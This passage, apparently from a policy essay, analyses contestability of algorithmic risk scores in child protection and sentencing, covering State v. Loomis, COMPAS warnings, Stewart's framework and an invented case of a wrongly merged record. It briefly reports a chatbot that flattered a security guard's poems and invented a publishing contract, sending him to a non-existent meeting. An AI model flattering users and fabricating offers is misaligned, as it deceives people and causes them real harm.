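3. People who accept that option, or fail to appeal, then appear to have chosen although they had little chance to.
4. Disadvantaged people suffer most, because they have fewer advisers and less room for mistakes.

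Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong. A chatbot praised his poems, invented a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and sent him to a meeting that never took place. That chatbot is very different from a risk-scoring tool, but Ji also mentions systems that classify a family's need, and the argument fits some clients. A mother may sign up for a "voluntary" parenting course that the agency offers because she expects a judge to hear about it if she refuses. If she then agrees to a drug test and a home visit for the same reason, she may find six months later that she has accepted a supervision plan nobody ordered.

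In her case, however, the threat of court means she has no real choice, and that would be true even if the agency used a paper checklist. She is also under no illusion, since she knows why she signed. Ji presents no data on how often AI has the claimed effect and no clear way to recognise it. The illusion can arise even when a client has plenty of options and feels no pressure, so neither the options nor the client's own account could count as evidence against it. Taken too far, the argument would let officials dismiss a poor client's considered consent.

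An agency could test a narrower claim by asking clients what they think would happen if they refused, then comparing their answers with what happened to people who did refuse. Ji is also right that researchers studying human oversight mostly ask whether the official can exercise judgement, and seldom whether the person assessed can question the result. The paper's practical proposals include lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, chances to revisit it, and help in returning to options it closed off. These would help an involuntary client more than a consent form would.

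### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it, said he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. He scored high on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

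Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out the three claims he made under the constitutional right to due process. First, he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but couldn't check the score because the tool's maker kept the scoring method secret. Second, he had a right to an individual sentence, but the score rested on data about groups. Third, the tool took his sex into account.

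The court rejected all three arguments. On the first, it pointed to a list of 21 questions and answers attached to the score, such as how many times police had arrested Loomis (12). He could check those answers and argue that the score was wrong. On the second, it held that a judge who weighs the score with other factors still gives an individual sentence. On the third, it found that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

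The court did restrict future use. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and should carry five warnings, which FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* reproduces with the full opinion:

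- The maker's claim to secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies question whether the tool overrates the risk from minority offenders.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- The tool was meant for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

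### What the warnings gave the defendant

Loomis gained nothing from the ruling, because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A later defendant can cite the warnings in argument, and can appeal if a judge gives no reason except the score. But a judge who names the score and two other reasons is safe from such an appeal, because only the judge knows how much the score counted.

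The warnings are also written for the wrong person. They caution the judge but don't show the defendant how the tool weighed his 12 arrests, or what he would have scored if 4 of them belonged to somebody else. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubts that they will help judges much either. They don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge can't tell how far to discount the score, and a high score may lead to a harsher sentence without the judge noticing. Loomis's own case supports this doubt, because the judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation even though the report already cautioned that it was not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison.

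*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) makes the more basic objection that a judge who can't see the reasons for a prediction, however conscientious, can't know how much weight to give it. The sentencing judge said that the score reinforced his own view of Loomis's record. But according to the maker's guide, the score depended largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted the same arrests twice and taken the second count as confirmation of the first.

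Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case. That would at least have given a defendant something specific to dispute. She admitted that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made the tool.

### What an agency can still offer

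An agency that denies clients the right to decline owes them a better chance to show that its decision is wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know the reason for a decision, or may know it but be unable to check it. They may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or get a hearing that has no standards. They may also win and see nothing change.

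Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none in 1 of 11. These figures can't predict how a parent's complaint would fare. The collection includes regulators' settlements and formal findings, which are successes by definition, and Stewart cautions that the pattern doesn't show that access causes success. (The paper also misreads *Loomis*. It has the court calling the tool's secrecy "a significant problem", when Abrahamson was describing the judges' own confusion.)

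The agency must first tell these clients that they can't refuse the score and explain what they can do instead. It should then let them see the data, as a list of questions and answers like the one Loomis received, without the name of whoever made the report or a former partner's address. Few parents get to see this data. An Associated Press story in Youth Today describes the Hackneys, a Pennsylvania couple who lost custody of their baby after she arrived at hospital severely dehydrated. They and their lawyer believe that Allegheny's tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities. Neither the county nor the developers ever explained which variables it may have used about them, so the couple can't find out whether they are right.

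The client also needs a way to correct the data. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups behind the HRDAG analysis, lists among its findings that Allegheny's tool had no mechanism to amend past data. But correction can't help a mother who did attend a mental health clinic and objects to that accurate record counting against her. Only the people who run the model can act on her objection, so the agency should pass such complaints to them and publish the answer.

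To give people reasons for a result, Stewart proposes letting them test the system with changed inputs, such as a file without the disputed record. In child protection, a complaints officer should run the test, because a parent who could try every change might learn that clinic visits raise the score and stop going.

The last two parts are a reassessment by a worker who has not seen the score, and an appeal with a deadline that binds the agency as well as the client. Some clients have a legal right to a human review, but an agency can offer one to all clients.

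### A wrong record, from complaint to corrected decision

In an invented example, a neighbour reports that Ana Ruiz's six-year-old son is alone in the evenings. The county's software adds to her file the records of another woman with the same name and date of birth, including three old reports and a court's removal of a baby in 2019. The score is 17, and the hotline sends an investigator, who finds that the boy's grandmother looks after him while Ana works nights. The agency still opens a case with fortnightly visits because of the 2019 removal. When Ana insists that she has never lost a child, the investigator writes that she "minimises her history".

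| Working day | What the agency does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends a letter that lists the records behind the decision and explains how to dispute them | Ana sees a removal she doesn't recognise |
| 1 | Takes her complaint by phone and marks the records as disputed | Visits pause, since nobody has found present danger |
| 4 | Compares the court file with her identity documents | The removal and the three reports belong to the other woman |
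| 5 | Separates the files, alerts everyone who received the wrong one, and reruns the model as of the day of the call | The score falls from 17 to 7 |
| 8 | Gives the allegation, the correct history and the investigator's observations to a caseworker who has seen neither score | The caseworker finds no reason for visits |
| 10 | Closes the case and sends Ana written reasons | Ana has 20 working days to appeal to someone outside the team, who must answer within 15 |

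The agency ordered the visits because staff had read about the removal, so rerunning the model would not have been enough. Ana would have needed a new assessment even if her score had fallen only to 16. Someone also has to remove the remark about her "history" from the notes before the second caseworker reads them. A correction doesn't guarantee that the agency will change its decision. If the investigator had found the boy alone at night, the second caseworker might well have kept the visits.

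Two mistakes could remain after the agency apologizes. The investigation is now part of Ana's record, and a model that counts past investigations will score her higher next time, so the agency has to exclude this one from the model's data. The other Ana Ruiz's file may be missing a removal. If she has a child at home, her score has been too low, and the agency should rerun it the same day.

The agency should also look for other families with the same problem. If the matching software had mixed up 1 in 200 of the 8,000 adults it scored that year with someone else, 40 people would have wrong records, and most would never have complained.

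### When refusal looks like non-cooperation

Ana's denial was true, but the investigator took it as a sign that she was hiding something. A client who refuses a recorder or appeals a decision risks being misread in the same way. The consequences are worse for involuntary clients than for voluntary ones, because the word "uncooperative" in a court report can lead a court to remove a child from a parent or send someone on probation back to prison.

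An agency can't hide a refusal from the worker who heard it, but the worker can record what the client did. "Mother answered every question and asked me to take notes by hand" is accurate and harmless, while "mother did not engage fully with the assessment" describes the same meeting and could damage her in court. A probation officer who reports a breach should have to name the condition the client broke, and accepting transcription is not a condition unless the court ordered it.

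Clients may refuse several things at once, and the agency has to treat each refusal separately. A father who declines the software but lets the worker see his children has not obstructed anything. If he also refuses to let the worker in, the worker should respond to that refusal, as they would have to if the software did not exist.

Managers can check whether staff follow these rules by searching files for words such as "uncooperative" and "resistant". Suppose such words appear in the files of 12 of 60 clients who refused the software (20%) and 48 of 600 who accepted it (8%). Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p ≈ 0.002), but the clients who refused may have been harder to work with in other ways. A manager would have to read the 12 files to see whether each describes something the client did other than refuse the software.
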